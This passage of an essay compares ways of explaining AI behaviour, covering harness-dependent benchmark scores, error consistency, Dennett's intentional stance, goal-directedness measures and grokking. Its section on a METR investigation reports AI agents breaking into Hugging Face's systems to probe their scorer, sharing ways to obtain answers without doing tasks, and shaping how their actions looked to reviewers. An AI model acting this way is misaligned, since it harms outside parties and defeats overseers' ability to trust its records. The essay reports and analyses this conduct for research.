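On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, like someone playing with amnesia and a notebook. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, which is more like a person's memory. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same effect, scoring 7.8 per cent on the official harness and 38.3 per cent on OpenAI's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Comparisons across harnesses are therefore misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) notes that TNW's own launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per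 cent without mentioning that the harnesses differed.

The same model's score of 99.9 per cent makes it hard to believe that Astra only picks up fragments of each game's rules and often fails to combine them, as the 62.7 per cent alone might have suggested. One could object that the adapter supplied part of the ability. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, sensibly rules out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, and accepts general settings available to every customer. Preserving a model's own reasoning gives it no information about the games. But ARC Prize also thinks that a truly general system should manage with the Standard harness, where deciding what to write down is part of the task. If so, the lower score reflects a real weakness in keeping notes, not in working out rules.

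This reasoning could be used to excuse every failure. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the parts of the system that explain its successes also caused the failure. If they did, the failure counts against the competence. The most direct way to find out is to look inside the model.

The other error, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to assume that a model lacks real competence because it succeeds by a method that people do not use. A network that stored a huge table of sums would not be competent at addition, since it could not handle new ones. But a network with a general method would be, even if its method were nothing like ours. Nanda and colleagues found such a method in a network trained on modular addition. Mechanistic chauvinism differs from anthropofabulation, which exaggerates how well people perform.

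Millière and Rathkopf expect the objection that human minds must be the yardstick because they are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. They agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat those abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as a condition that a system must meet. They argue that what matters is whether the system's method is general and flexible. This seems right if the question is what a model can do. It is less convincing when someone wants to use a model as a stand-in for people, for example to try out a survey. For that purpose, it is a defect if a general method makes different mistakes from the ones people make, and calling it a defect is not chauvinism.

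### Comparing mistakes

To rank explanations by distance, one has to measure it. Accuracy is not enough, because two systems can be equally accurate and get different items wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, propose a measure called error consistency, or κ (kappa). It compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same items with how often that would happen by chance:

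κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Suppose both observers are 80 per cent accurate and agree on 76 per cent of the items. By chance, both would be right on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent, so the expected agreement is 68 per cent. Then κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Out of 100 items, these observers share eight mistakes, where chance would give four. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items, and a κ of 0 means their mistakes are unrelated.

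Geirhos and colleagues compared people with networks that recognise objects. In one experiment, each of 1,280 pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. κ averaged 0.331 between people, but was only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. The networks were much more consistent with one another, even when their designs differed.

The measure registers only whether an answer is right, so if one observer mistakes a cat for a dog and another mistakes it for a lorry, they count as agreeing. Shared mistakes are necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient, because two systems can give the same answers by different methods.

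Error consistency describes a whole system, but one can also apply it to rival explanations if each is exact enough to predict particular mistakes. Suppose that people get 90 of 100 stories about moved objects right. A belief-tracking account also predicts 90 right answers, and six of its ten predicted mistakes fall on stories that people get wrong. A word-association account predicts 90 right answers too, but only one of its mistakes falls on a story that people get wrong. In both cases, the agreement expected by chance is 82 per cent. The first account's predictions match people's results on 92 stories, which gives a κ of about 0.56, and the second's match on 82, which gives a κ of 0. Word association is therefore further from human cognition and, by this measure, lower. This does not show which account is true of the model. To begin to test that, one would compare each account's predicted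 mistakes with the model's own.

### Comparing insides

Another way to measure the distance is to compare how two systems represent things. Nobody can match the units of a network to the neurons of a brain one by one, but representational similarity analysis doesn't require this. Researchers show both systems the same pictures. Then, for each pair of pictures, they measure how similar a system's two internal responses are. If a cat and a dog produce similar activity in both systems, and a lorry produces something different in both, the two sets of similarities match. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) distinguishes this method from those that first align the dimensions of the two sets of activity, and recommends using several measures together because each captures a distinct aspect of similarity.

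Two systems can be similar internally but behave differently, or vice versa. According to *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), identical representations guarantee identical behaviour only if both systems turn representations into answers in the same way.

The measures disagree a good deal. CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system, led Brain-Score, a benchmark that grades networks partly on how well their activity predicts that of neurons. But its error consistency with people was 0.066, no better than that of ResNet-50. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) compared 69 measures of likeness to human or other neural and behavioural data across 80 networks, and found an average correlation between measures of only 0.198. Some correlations were negative, so a network that seemed closer to people by one measure tended to seem further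 away by another.

The problem persists in newer models. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 45 vision models four tasks that test how people group what they see, such as picking the odd one out of three colours. A model's rank on one task was a poor predictor of its rank on the others, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. On recognising objects from their silhouettes, 34 of the models were more accurate than the human observers. Only four of these, all commercial models, were as consistent with people as people were with each other, which shows that high accuracy and human-like mistakes can go together.

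Developers can also train a model to resemble people. In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model they had trained further on the choices of more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than most of the models psychologists had built for those tasks. Critics, among them the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, replied that predicting people's choices does not show that Centaur makes them as people do, and that Centaur can recall far longer strings of digits than any ordinary person. How close Centaur is to human cognition therefore depends on whether one measures its choices or the limits of its memory.

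### Beyond human performance

When machines did worse than people at most things, a system unlike us was usually also worse than us, so distance from human cognition could pass for a ranking from high to low. It no longer can, because a system can now differ from a typical person by performing better. ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public, using as each level's baseline the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

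Error consistency (κ) places a system that guesses and a system that makes no mistakes about equally far from humans. Suppose people get 80 per cent of a test right. A system that guesses between two answers will have a κ of about 0 with them, because its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. A system that gets everything right will have a κ of exactly 0, because the observed and expected agreement are both 80 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues therefore restrict the measure to tests on which neither side is perfect or at chance.

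Buckner mentions AlphaFold, a network that predicted the shapes of folded proteins better than specialists did. It may well detect patterns that no person can see, but that is hardly a reason to call its method lower. If distance from human cognition counted as "lower" only where a system does worse than people, performance alone would determine the ranking.

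## Comparing belief-and-desire explanations with mechanical descriptions

People predict one another's behaviour every day without knowing anything about brains. If a woman wants to catch the 8:15 train and believes it will leave on time, she will probably be on the platform by 8:15. Dennett called this method the intentional stance. It involves treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. The last of the six yardsticks is for comparing these belief-and-desire explanations with mechanical descriptions of the same behaviour.

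Dennett's standard example is a chess computer. An observer on the physical stance would predict its next move from its circuits and their voltages, which is possible in principle but far too slow to be practical. On the design stance, the observer assumes that the machine works as designed and predicts the move by following the rules of its program. On the intentional stance, the observer doesn't need to know the circuits or the program, but assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and so predicts that it will probably take an undefended queen.

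The intentional prediction is quick, but it fails if the program has a bug, and it doesn't determine which of two equally good moves the program will make. For some objects it doesn't help at all, as in Dennett's example of a falling stone, which Orseau and colleagues discuss. One could claim that the stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other path. Newton's laws predict the path directly.

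The design stance is harder to take towards a transformer because no engineer wrote the method it uses. Researchers have to reconstruct the method, as Prakash and colleagues did with lookbacks, and they have done so for only a small part of what large models do. People have to explain the rest by describing billions of parameters, guessing informally at the model's habits, or talking about what it believes and wants.

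### When a pattern is real

Talk of beliefs might be a convenient fiction. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which physicists need even though nobody could find one by cutting a ball open. He contrasts these with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless.

Dennett uses the idea behind description length to decide which patterns are real. He had a program print ten rows of 90 dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, and corrupt some of the dots at random. Copying a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. One can instead describe the regular blocks and then list the exceptions. With an ideal code, the exceptions take about 73 bits if 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, 422 bits at 10 per cent and 730 at 25 per cent. At 50 per cent they take the full 900, because no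 trace of the blocks remains. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Two observers can also find different patterns in the same data, one simple with many exceptions and the other complicated with few, and both can be real.

A shorter description also lets us predict behaviour with less computation. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to their neighbours, five live cells can form a "glider" that moves one square diagonally every four steps. One could find a glider's position after 400 steps by updating 10,000 cells 400 times, or by dividing 400 by four to get the number of squares it has moved diagonally. Dennett adds that someone could build a chess computer out of such cells, and that the quickest way to predict what the cells will do would be to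 work out the best chess move.

*Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* rejects the distinction between real and bogus patterns and treats every pattern in data as evidence of some structure in the world. On either view, successful predictions from beliefs and desires show that something about the system's organisation makes them succeed, but not what that organisation is.

### The shorter theory and the richer mind

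The explanation "It wants to win" takes four words, while the chess program's code may take thousands of lines. The explanation is therefore lower by theory simplicity. But it credits the machine with an aim, beliefs about the board and an ability to choose means to an end, which would put it near the top of Morgan's scale. Morgan noticed this conflict himself when he granted that it is often simpler to say that an animal reasoned.

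How serious the conflict is depends on what we mean when we say that a machine has a belief. If we mean that it contains a separate inner state for each belief, then the explanation does posit a richer mind, and this should count against it. Dennett thinks that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that others can reliably predict by ascribing them. On that view, the short explanation adds nothing to the machinery, so the objection that it posits a richer mind is much weaker.

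Dennett discussed Morgan's canon in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), using vervet monkeys as his main example. They have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When a monkey sees a leopard and calls, the others run into the trees. The lowest explanation is that the sight alarms the monkey and makes it call, much as a person screams. The next explanation up is that the monkey wants the others to run into the trees. The one above that is that it wants them to believe there is a leopard, and the series continues as far as wants about beliefs about wants. Dennett took the canon to recommend the most "killjoy" explanation that covers everything observed.

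Dennett did not want researchers to stop at the killjoy explanation before trying the others, because the higher ones suggest what to look for. A monkey that calls to inform others has no reason to call when it is alone, whereas a scream does not depend on an audience. Dennett also reports that one group of monkeys was losing a fight over territory until one of its members gave the leopard call, although there was no leopard. Every monkey ran for the trees, and the fight stopped. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, argues that nobody can interpret such one-off episodes, since an explanation by belief has to cover a whole class of situations. Dennett used them to suggest situations that experimenters could then arrange.

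Dennett meant the method to be provisional. It lets a researcher describe what an animal can do without avoiding mental terms, as a behaviourist would, and without guessing too early how its brain does it. His later work was more sparing in attributing comprehension. *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (2018) compares Morgan's canon to a rule Dennett proposed in 2017, which warns against "extravagant anthropomorphism" where an explanation does not need comprehension. A system could therefore have beliefs in Dennett's undemanding sense while understanding very little.

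### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues scored the two descriptions of their triangle in the balloon maze in order to calculate the probability that it is an agent, which they did with Bayes' rule:

P(agent | path) = M<sub>agent</sub> / (M<sub>agent</sub> + M<sub>device</sub>)

M<sub>agent</sub> is the probability of the observed path if the triangle is heading for a balloon, averaged over the four balloons and all rates of error. M<sub>device</sub> is the probability of the path if the triangle only reacts, averaged over the possible ways of reacting. The formula gives the two hypotheses equal weight before the triangle moves.

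The scores in nats are −ln M, so a difference between scores converts directly into odds. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was shorter by 6.85 nats, and e<sup>6.85</sup> is about 940, so the path was some 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. Other runs gave these results:

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
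| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| To the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 | Over 99.99% |
| Along the walls, turning at each corner | 20.1 | 45.6 | Under 0.01% |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

The method can recognise an inefficient agent. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon where 36 would have been enough, but it still counts as an agent because the balloon is hard to reach by merely reacting.

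The last two rows call for more caution. The method could not consider whether the triangle following the walls "wants to avoid walls", because the list of goals contained only balloons. For the random moves, the formula gives a probability of 92 per cent that the triangle is a device. But a third description, that every move is a random choice among four directions, would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which beats both. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the hypotheses it is given, so a high probability for one may only mean that the other is worse.

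### Scoring the assumption of a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call the answer maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision with m options, it is

MEG = max<sub>β</sub> of the average of [ln p<sub>β</sub>(choice) − ln(1/m)]

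p<sub>β</sub>(choice) = e<sup>β × value of that choice</sup> / the sum of the same term over all m options

β measures how reliably the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and at large β it almost always takes the best option. For each level of success, the formula uses the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so the prediction depends only on the goal. The score uses the β that best predicts the system's behaviour, so an imperfect system can still count as having a goal.

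"Measuring Goal-Directedness" illustrates maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) with a mouse that has cheese either to its left or to its right. Cheese is worth +1 to the mouse and no cheese −1, and β sets how strongly the model expects the mouse to pursue the cheese. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is ln 2, since 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average of ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the mouse's actual move, is then −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options. Doubling both values doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same symmetry between wanting something and wanting to avoid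 it.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested artificial agents that had to reach a goal on a windy grid with a cliff. As they widened the goal from one square to four, the best-performing agents' score for that goal fell, because many ways of moving now succeeded, which made success weaker evidence of aiming. Morgan's argument, as Clatterbuck and Sober reconstruct it, has a similar step, in which an action that is easy to produce without the higher faculty is not evidence of it. When the researchers had an algorithm search for the goal that best predicted the agents' behaviour, the score stayed high. The agents were heading for the nearest goal squares, and "wants the nearest squares" predicts that better than "wants any of the four".

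The comparison of agents and devices tests a goal against a mechanical alternative, but MEG tests it only against chance. A mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese by reflex therefore gets the full 0.69. Ranking the reflex against the goal would require scoring the reflex's predictions too, and in a single type of situation these would be the same as the goal's.

Applying MEG to a language model requires choosing what the goal is about. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system without randomness gets the maximum score for its own actions, since one can always invent a goal of doing exactly what it does. Scoring a model on the text it writes would therefore be uninformative, and an effect of the text would be a more useful target. Consider a chatbot that recommends one of four phones to customers, who buy what it suggests. If it names the sponsor's phone in 55 per cent of conversations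 and each of the others in 15 per cent, the goal of selling the sponsor's phone has a MEG of 0.20, out of a possible 1.39. A habit of naming the phone that was most common in the training text could produce the same figures. Changing the sponsor would separate the two explanations, since the recommendations should change only if the chatbot has the goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but MEG covers only the situations in which someone has measured it.

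### A motive in a real investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a Redwood Research researcher to OpenAI for six days to find out why. They had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the attack by what the agents wanted, which was mainly to learn how the program scoring them worked and less to steal answers.

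This explanation depends on a false belief. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and early on they found a way to work out the answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject answers obtained this way, and they warned newcomers not to look at the answers for fear of spoiling their records. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included any such check, and the answers would have passed. The agents therefore weren't just doing whatever raised their scores, because handing in the answers would have raised them. To explain what they did, we have to mention what they believed, as we do to explain why Ann looks in the drawer.

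METR's second explanation for agents joining in is a general inclination to help "peers". Some agents ran experiments for the group that put their own tasks at risk. A possible lower explanation is that they were doing as asked, since developers train language models to follow instructions. Other agents were asking for help, sometimes insistently, and at least one recruiter pointed out that the agent it was addressing had no score left to lose. Some agents volunteered, which counts somewhat against mere compliance, but the evidence does not clearly favour a wish to help over a habit of doing as asked.

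The agents were careful about how their actions would look in the record, but not about their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full record could also have read. METR suggests two explanations and does not choose between them. Training may have left the agents unconcerned about scorers reading their reasoning, which is closer to a habit, or they may have picked up a belief about how such scorers usually work.

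The investigators could not run the main model involved, so they could not test the motive, for example by telling the agents that no check existed and seeing whether they handed in their answers. They also left much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. Still, one sentence about what the agents wanted and believed covers much of what some 700 agents did, and no mechanical description of similar length was available.

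### Any system can have some goal

Critics of the intentional stance object that finding a goal is no achievement if people can invent one for any behaviour. In this sense, even a stone has a goal, and so does a chatbot that "wants" to write exactly the text it writes.

MacDermott and colleagues mention two remedies. One is to restrict goals to effects outside the system's own actions, as MEG does when it scores the mouse on whether it gets the cheese. The other is to penalise complicated goals, as Orseau and colleagues do in the general version of their method. A goal invented to fit the behaviour exactly is then as long as a list of the behaviour, so it does not shorten the description. However, the penalty depends on the vocabulary used to state the goal. Restricting goals to outside effects means choosing which effects to measure, and a system pursuing something nobody thought to measure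 will get a misleadingly low score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore regard MEG as the evidence that the chosen variables provide about a goal, and do not count a low score as proof that there is none.

Chess computers are a harder case than stones, because we can predict their moves by assuming they aim to win. Dennett was willing to attribute beliefs to them. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, replies that their "beliefs" concern a single game, while a language model has belief-like states about almost anything people can put into words and can combine them to reach new conclusions. So people and language models may share a kind of state worth studying, even if including chess computers would make the category too broad to explain much.

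### Predicting well without believing

The other main objection is that attributing beliefs to a system could predict its behaviour well even if it had none. For Fodor, a belief is a relation to a structured inner representation whose parts the system can recombine into other thoughts, and a system could behave as predicted without such representations. Fodor also thought that attributing beliefs to people works so well because people really have them, and one could extend that argument to language models. But a model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is another possible reason why human psychology fits what it writes.

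That reason applies most strongly to what models write about themselves, such as the descriptions of conscious experience that Grzankowski and colleagues discuss. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had a copy of its model Claude run a vending machine. Shevlin recounts that the model claimed to have visited an address in person and offered to deliver goods in a blue blazer and a red tie. Anyone who predicted its behaviour from those statements would have been wrong. METR relied partly on what the agents wrote, but the agents also acted on the belief METR ascribes to them, as when they warned newcomers away from the answers.

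Shevlin replies to the objection by distinguishing between mental concepts. Some are deep, meaning they apply only if the right sort of process is at work underneath. Mental imagery is one example. About 4 per cent of people report having none, yet they do well on tasks such as rotating an object in the mind. We conclude that they manage without imagery, not that they have a different kind. Nausea and pain are also deep. Belief and desire are shallower, since people usually ascribe them based on a stable pattern of behaviour. If a friend refuses meat and campaigns against farms, we conclude that she thinks eating meat is wrong, without asking how her brain stores the opinion.

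The difference between shallow and deep ascriptions affects which explanation is lower. A shallow ascription commits us to much less than Morgan's "higher faculty" does, and a mechanical description need not compete with it, because the two describe the system at different levels. A deep ascription makes a claim about the mechanism, so researchers can refute it by looking inside the system. METR's claim that the agents believed the scorer would check their records is shallow, and the agents' conduct is good evidence for it. METR also reports that agents often expressed great excitement on finding one another's messages. The records of what they did and wrote show this, but they cannot settle the deeper question of whether there was any excitement behind the words.

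Shevlin concludes that current AI assistants may be minimal agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. This is a middle way between two other views. On one, language models are mindless machines and every mental description of them is false. On the other, they are only playing roles, and we can use mental terms for them as we do for characters in a novel. Shevlin objects that such terms work for a novel because a real author with real beliefs wrote it. If there is nobody behind the model's role, its predictability needs another explanation. Recombined patterns from human text might explain the erratic output of early models, but they are a less convincing explanation for current assistants, which keep a steady character, take in new information and act on it.

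A realist can still insist that beliefs have particular features. Shevlin cites an account on which people acquire beliefs automatically and find evidence against them unpleasant, a description language models are unlikely to fit. He answers that the account may be true of human belief but not of belief in general. Similarly, vertebrates and insects can both see, even though light lowers the voltage in vertebrates' light-detecting cells and raises it in insects'. He also proposes treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how far a state responds to evidence and how freely it combines with other states. Two people who disagree about whether a model "really" believes something could then still agree on how it scores on each dimension, and on which of two explanations attributes more to it.

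## Worked ranking: memorizing and generalizing in modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. A small transformer can memorize the answers to its training examples, or it can learn a method that also works for pairs it wasn't trained on. Some networks memorize first and then switch to the general method in a single training run. Researchers understand the general method almost completely, so all six yardsticks can be tried on two real circuits, though much less is known about how the memorizing one works.

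### A long delay before success

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the switch in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in missing answers in operation tables. Every number was a separate symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it had almost no success until step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of the answers right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the grokking delay as the time a network takes to succeed on new cases divided by the time it takes to fit the training cases, which is about 1,000 in this run.

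The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects from 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one more per cent of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 per cent. For one contrived operation, x³ + xy² + y with a modulus of 97, the networks memorized their training examples but did not generalize in the time allowed, even with 95 per cent of the table.

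Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a single-layer transformer with four attention heads followed by 512 neurons. Its input is two numbers and an equals sign. With a modulus of 113 there are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them, about 3,831. An epoch is one pass through all the training pairs. The network had memorized these pairs by about epoch 1,400 but took until around epoch 10,000, about seven times as long, to get nearly all the other pairs right.

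### Numbers as angles

The general method resembles reading a clock. If twelve o'clock is at 0 degrees, each hour is 30 degrees further round. Four hours after eleven o'clock is 330 + 120 = 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or three o'clock. Full turns don't change the position on the dial, just as adding multiples of 12 doesn't change the hour. A dial with 113 positions would work the same way for addition modulo 113.

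The network stores each position on the dial as a cosine and a sine, not as an angle, so it needs some trigonometry to add two positions. The method has four steps:

1. The network's first matrix gives every number n the values cos(wn) and sin(wn), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many positions the hand moves for each unit. With k = 14, the number 1 sits fourteen positions after 0.
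2. The attention heads and neurons combine the values for the two inputs a and b:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The final matrices give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
4. The network adds up these scores for several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

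For eleven plus four on an ordinary clock, the formulas in step 2 give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which is the position of three o'clock. The formulas require multiplying a value from one input by a value from the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies what it copies from a token by a weight that depends on the tokens.

One frequency would be enough if the network could compare scores perfectly, but some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores from the two frequencies rules it out. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5, an answer wrong by 8 scores about 1.4, and one wrong by 16 scores about 2.6.

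Nanda and colleagues tested this account by editing the network. Five cosine waves accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its scores across all pairs and answers. When they kept only those five frequencies in the scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent. When they instead blocked the ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) through which the neurons affect the scores, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing. Networks with other random starting values used the same method, but with three or four frequencies, and not the same ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in an image-generating network that does modular addition with pictures.

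### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could go back through saved copies of the network and see when the general method had appeared. They used two measures. One is the loss when the network may use only the five frequencies, which indicates how well the general method would do on its own. The other is the loss on the training pairs when the network may use everything except the five frequencies, which indicates how far it still relies on memory. The measures divided training into three phases:

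- In the first 1,400 epochs the network memorized the training answers and made no use of the five frequencies.
- Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the general circuit formed. The ordinary training and test losses hardly moved, but the training answers came to depend more and more on the five frequencies, and the sum of the squared parameters fell.
- Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 the network shed most of what it had memorized, and the loss on new pairs suddenly dropped.

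So the general method was in place thousands of epochs before the network started to get new pairs right, and anyone who looked only at its answers would have dated the method too late.

The delay appears only with certain amounts of training data. With 60 per cent or more of the pairs, the network succeeded on new ones straight away, and with 10 or 20 per cent it still had not succeeded after 40,000 epochs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which uses a modulus of 97, trains on only 20 per cent of the pairs because the delay disappears with larger shares. The size of the table also matters. With a modulus of 401, a 30 per cent sample contains over 48,000 pairs, and the network learned the general method straight away.

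### Which circuit is cheaper

Nanda and colleagues speculated that memorizing becomes more complex with every training example while the general method does not, so memorizing must at some point become the more complex of the two. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned this into a testable theory. They call a circuit more efficient if it needs a smaller parameter norm (the square root of the sum of its squared parameters) to give the correct answer a certain score.

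Once a network gets every training answer right, raising the correct answer's score still lowers the loss a little, which favours larger parameters. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that engineers usually add, pushes the other way. An efficient circuit, which produces high scores from small parameters, does well under both pressures, so training should gradually strengthen it at the expense of a less efficient one. The delay arises if the efficient circuit also takes longer to learn. In a simulation with two ready-made circuits, Varma and colleagues found that generalization came late when both conditions held. It never came when they made the general circuit less efficient, and it came without delay when both circuits learned at the same speed.

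The general circuit does not have to change when the training set grows, but the memorizing circuit must store something for nearly every new example. Varma and colleagues therefore expected memorizing to be more efficient only below a critical number of training examples. They tested this on networks like the one Nanda and colleagues studied, also with a modulus of 113.

To measure memorizing alone, researchers trained networks on random answers, which can only be memorized. The norm these networks needed for a given score rose with the number of examples, while it stayed flat for networks that used the general method. But the memorizing networks varied widely, and some were more efficient than the general ones.

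The theory also predicted two behaviours that apparently nobody had reported. In the first, called ungrokking, a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorizing when training continues on a small part of the table. In the experiments, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from perfect to nearly zero once the training set was small enough. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to the size at which this happened. In the second, a network trained on a set near the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, might end up with a mixture of the two. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six finished with middling accuracy, 83 per cent in one case. Another run stayed at about 55 per cent for ten million epochs and then reached perfect accuracy.

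The critical size is approximate, however. Networks that started from the general method fell to about 70 per cent accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while one that started from random values reached the same accuracy with about 2,000. Varma and colleagues accept that the idea is oversimplified, since chance at the start of training affects which version of a circuit a network finds. They also say they do not understand the memorizing algorithm.

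### Few neurons or few frequencies

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked at how much of a network each circuit occupies. Each input is a list of 40 entries, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of the entries. The network had 1,000 neurons and had to learn which three from 1,000 training lists.

Merrill and colleagues removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights until just enough were left to reproduce all the network's predictions. While the network was memorizing, a large part of it had to stay. When it began to succeed on new lists, the number of neurons needed fell by orders of magnitude, and in five runs it ended at 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8. Eight neurons are enough because three entries have eight possible combinations, and each neuron can handle one. Merrill and colleagues also worked out a way to do it with six. Four would be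 enough, but none of the runs found that solution.

The few successful neurons had about the same average norm as the rest until shortly before the switch, when their norm grew rapidly and that of the others decayed. The network's total norm can therefore be smaller even when the successful neurons have larger parameters.

Whether the general circuit for modular addition counts as sparse depends on whether one counts neurons or frequencies. In the network Nanda and colleagues studied, 433 of the 512 neurons each worked mostly at a single frequency, so the circuit used most of the neurons but only five of 56 possible frequencies. When they replaced weight decay with a penalty that pushes individual weights towards zero, none of their networks succeeded on new pairs. They suspect that the penalty favours using few neurons, which makes it harder to use few frequencies.

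Merrill and colleagues also found that a network in the memorizing phase can do more than repeat the answers it was trained on. When they trained transformers on addition, accuracy on new pairs was above chance long before the switch. It matched the share of new pairs that can be solved by swapping the two numbers and looking up the answer. For division, where the order matters, accuracy was close to zero. In a network that sees 30 per cent of the pairs, swapping would solve roughly 30 per cent of the others. Varma and colleagues used random answers to isolate memorizing. Swapping doesn't work on random answers, so they may make memorizing look less efficient than it is when the answers are real sums.

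### The clock and the pizza

Networks that generalize do not always use the same circuit. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar one-layer networks on addition modulo 59. One, a standard transformer, used the method described above, which they call the clock. The other had constant attention weights, so its attention could not multiply anything. It also placed numbers on circles, but used the circles differently.

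The network took the point halfway between the two inputs. On a clock face, eleven and four lie at 330 and 120 degrees, and the point halfway between them lies near the centre, at 45 degrees. The halfway point between one and two is also at 45 degrees, and the one between seven and eight is directly opposite, at 225. All three pairs add up to three o'clock. Every answer has its own line through the centre, so the dial divides into thin slices like a pizza, with two opposite slices for each answer. The network needs only something like an absolute value to identify the slice, and ordinary neurons compute that easily.

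The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of four and ten is the centre, and so is the midpoint of five and eleven, but the answers are two and four. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close to it, and the correct answers get lower scores for those pairs. Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the methods apart. In the network with constant attention, the correct answer's score depended strongly on the difference between the two inputs. After they isolated single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

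That network got 32.8 per cent of all sums right when only one of its circles was kept, and 91.4 per cent with three. The standard transformer got every sum right with three. Networks combine several circles partly so that the circles compensate for one another's errors. Some networks ran several imperfect pizza algorithms in parallel, and others used arrangements that were not circles.

Which of these two methods is lower depends on the criterion. The pizza method uses a simpler operation, but it makes mistakes that the network then has to correct. The clock method is more familiar to people. Someone who saw only a network's answers could not tell which method it used.

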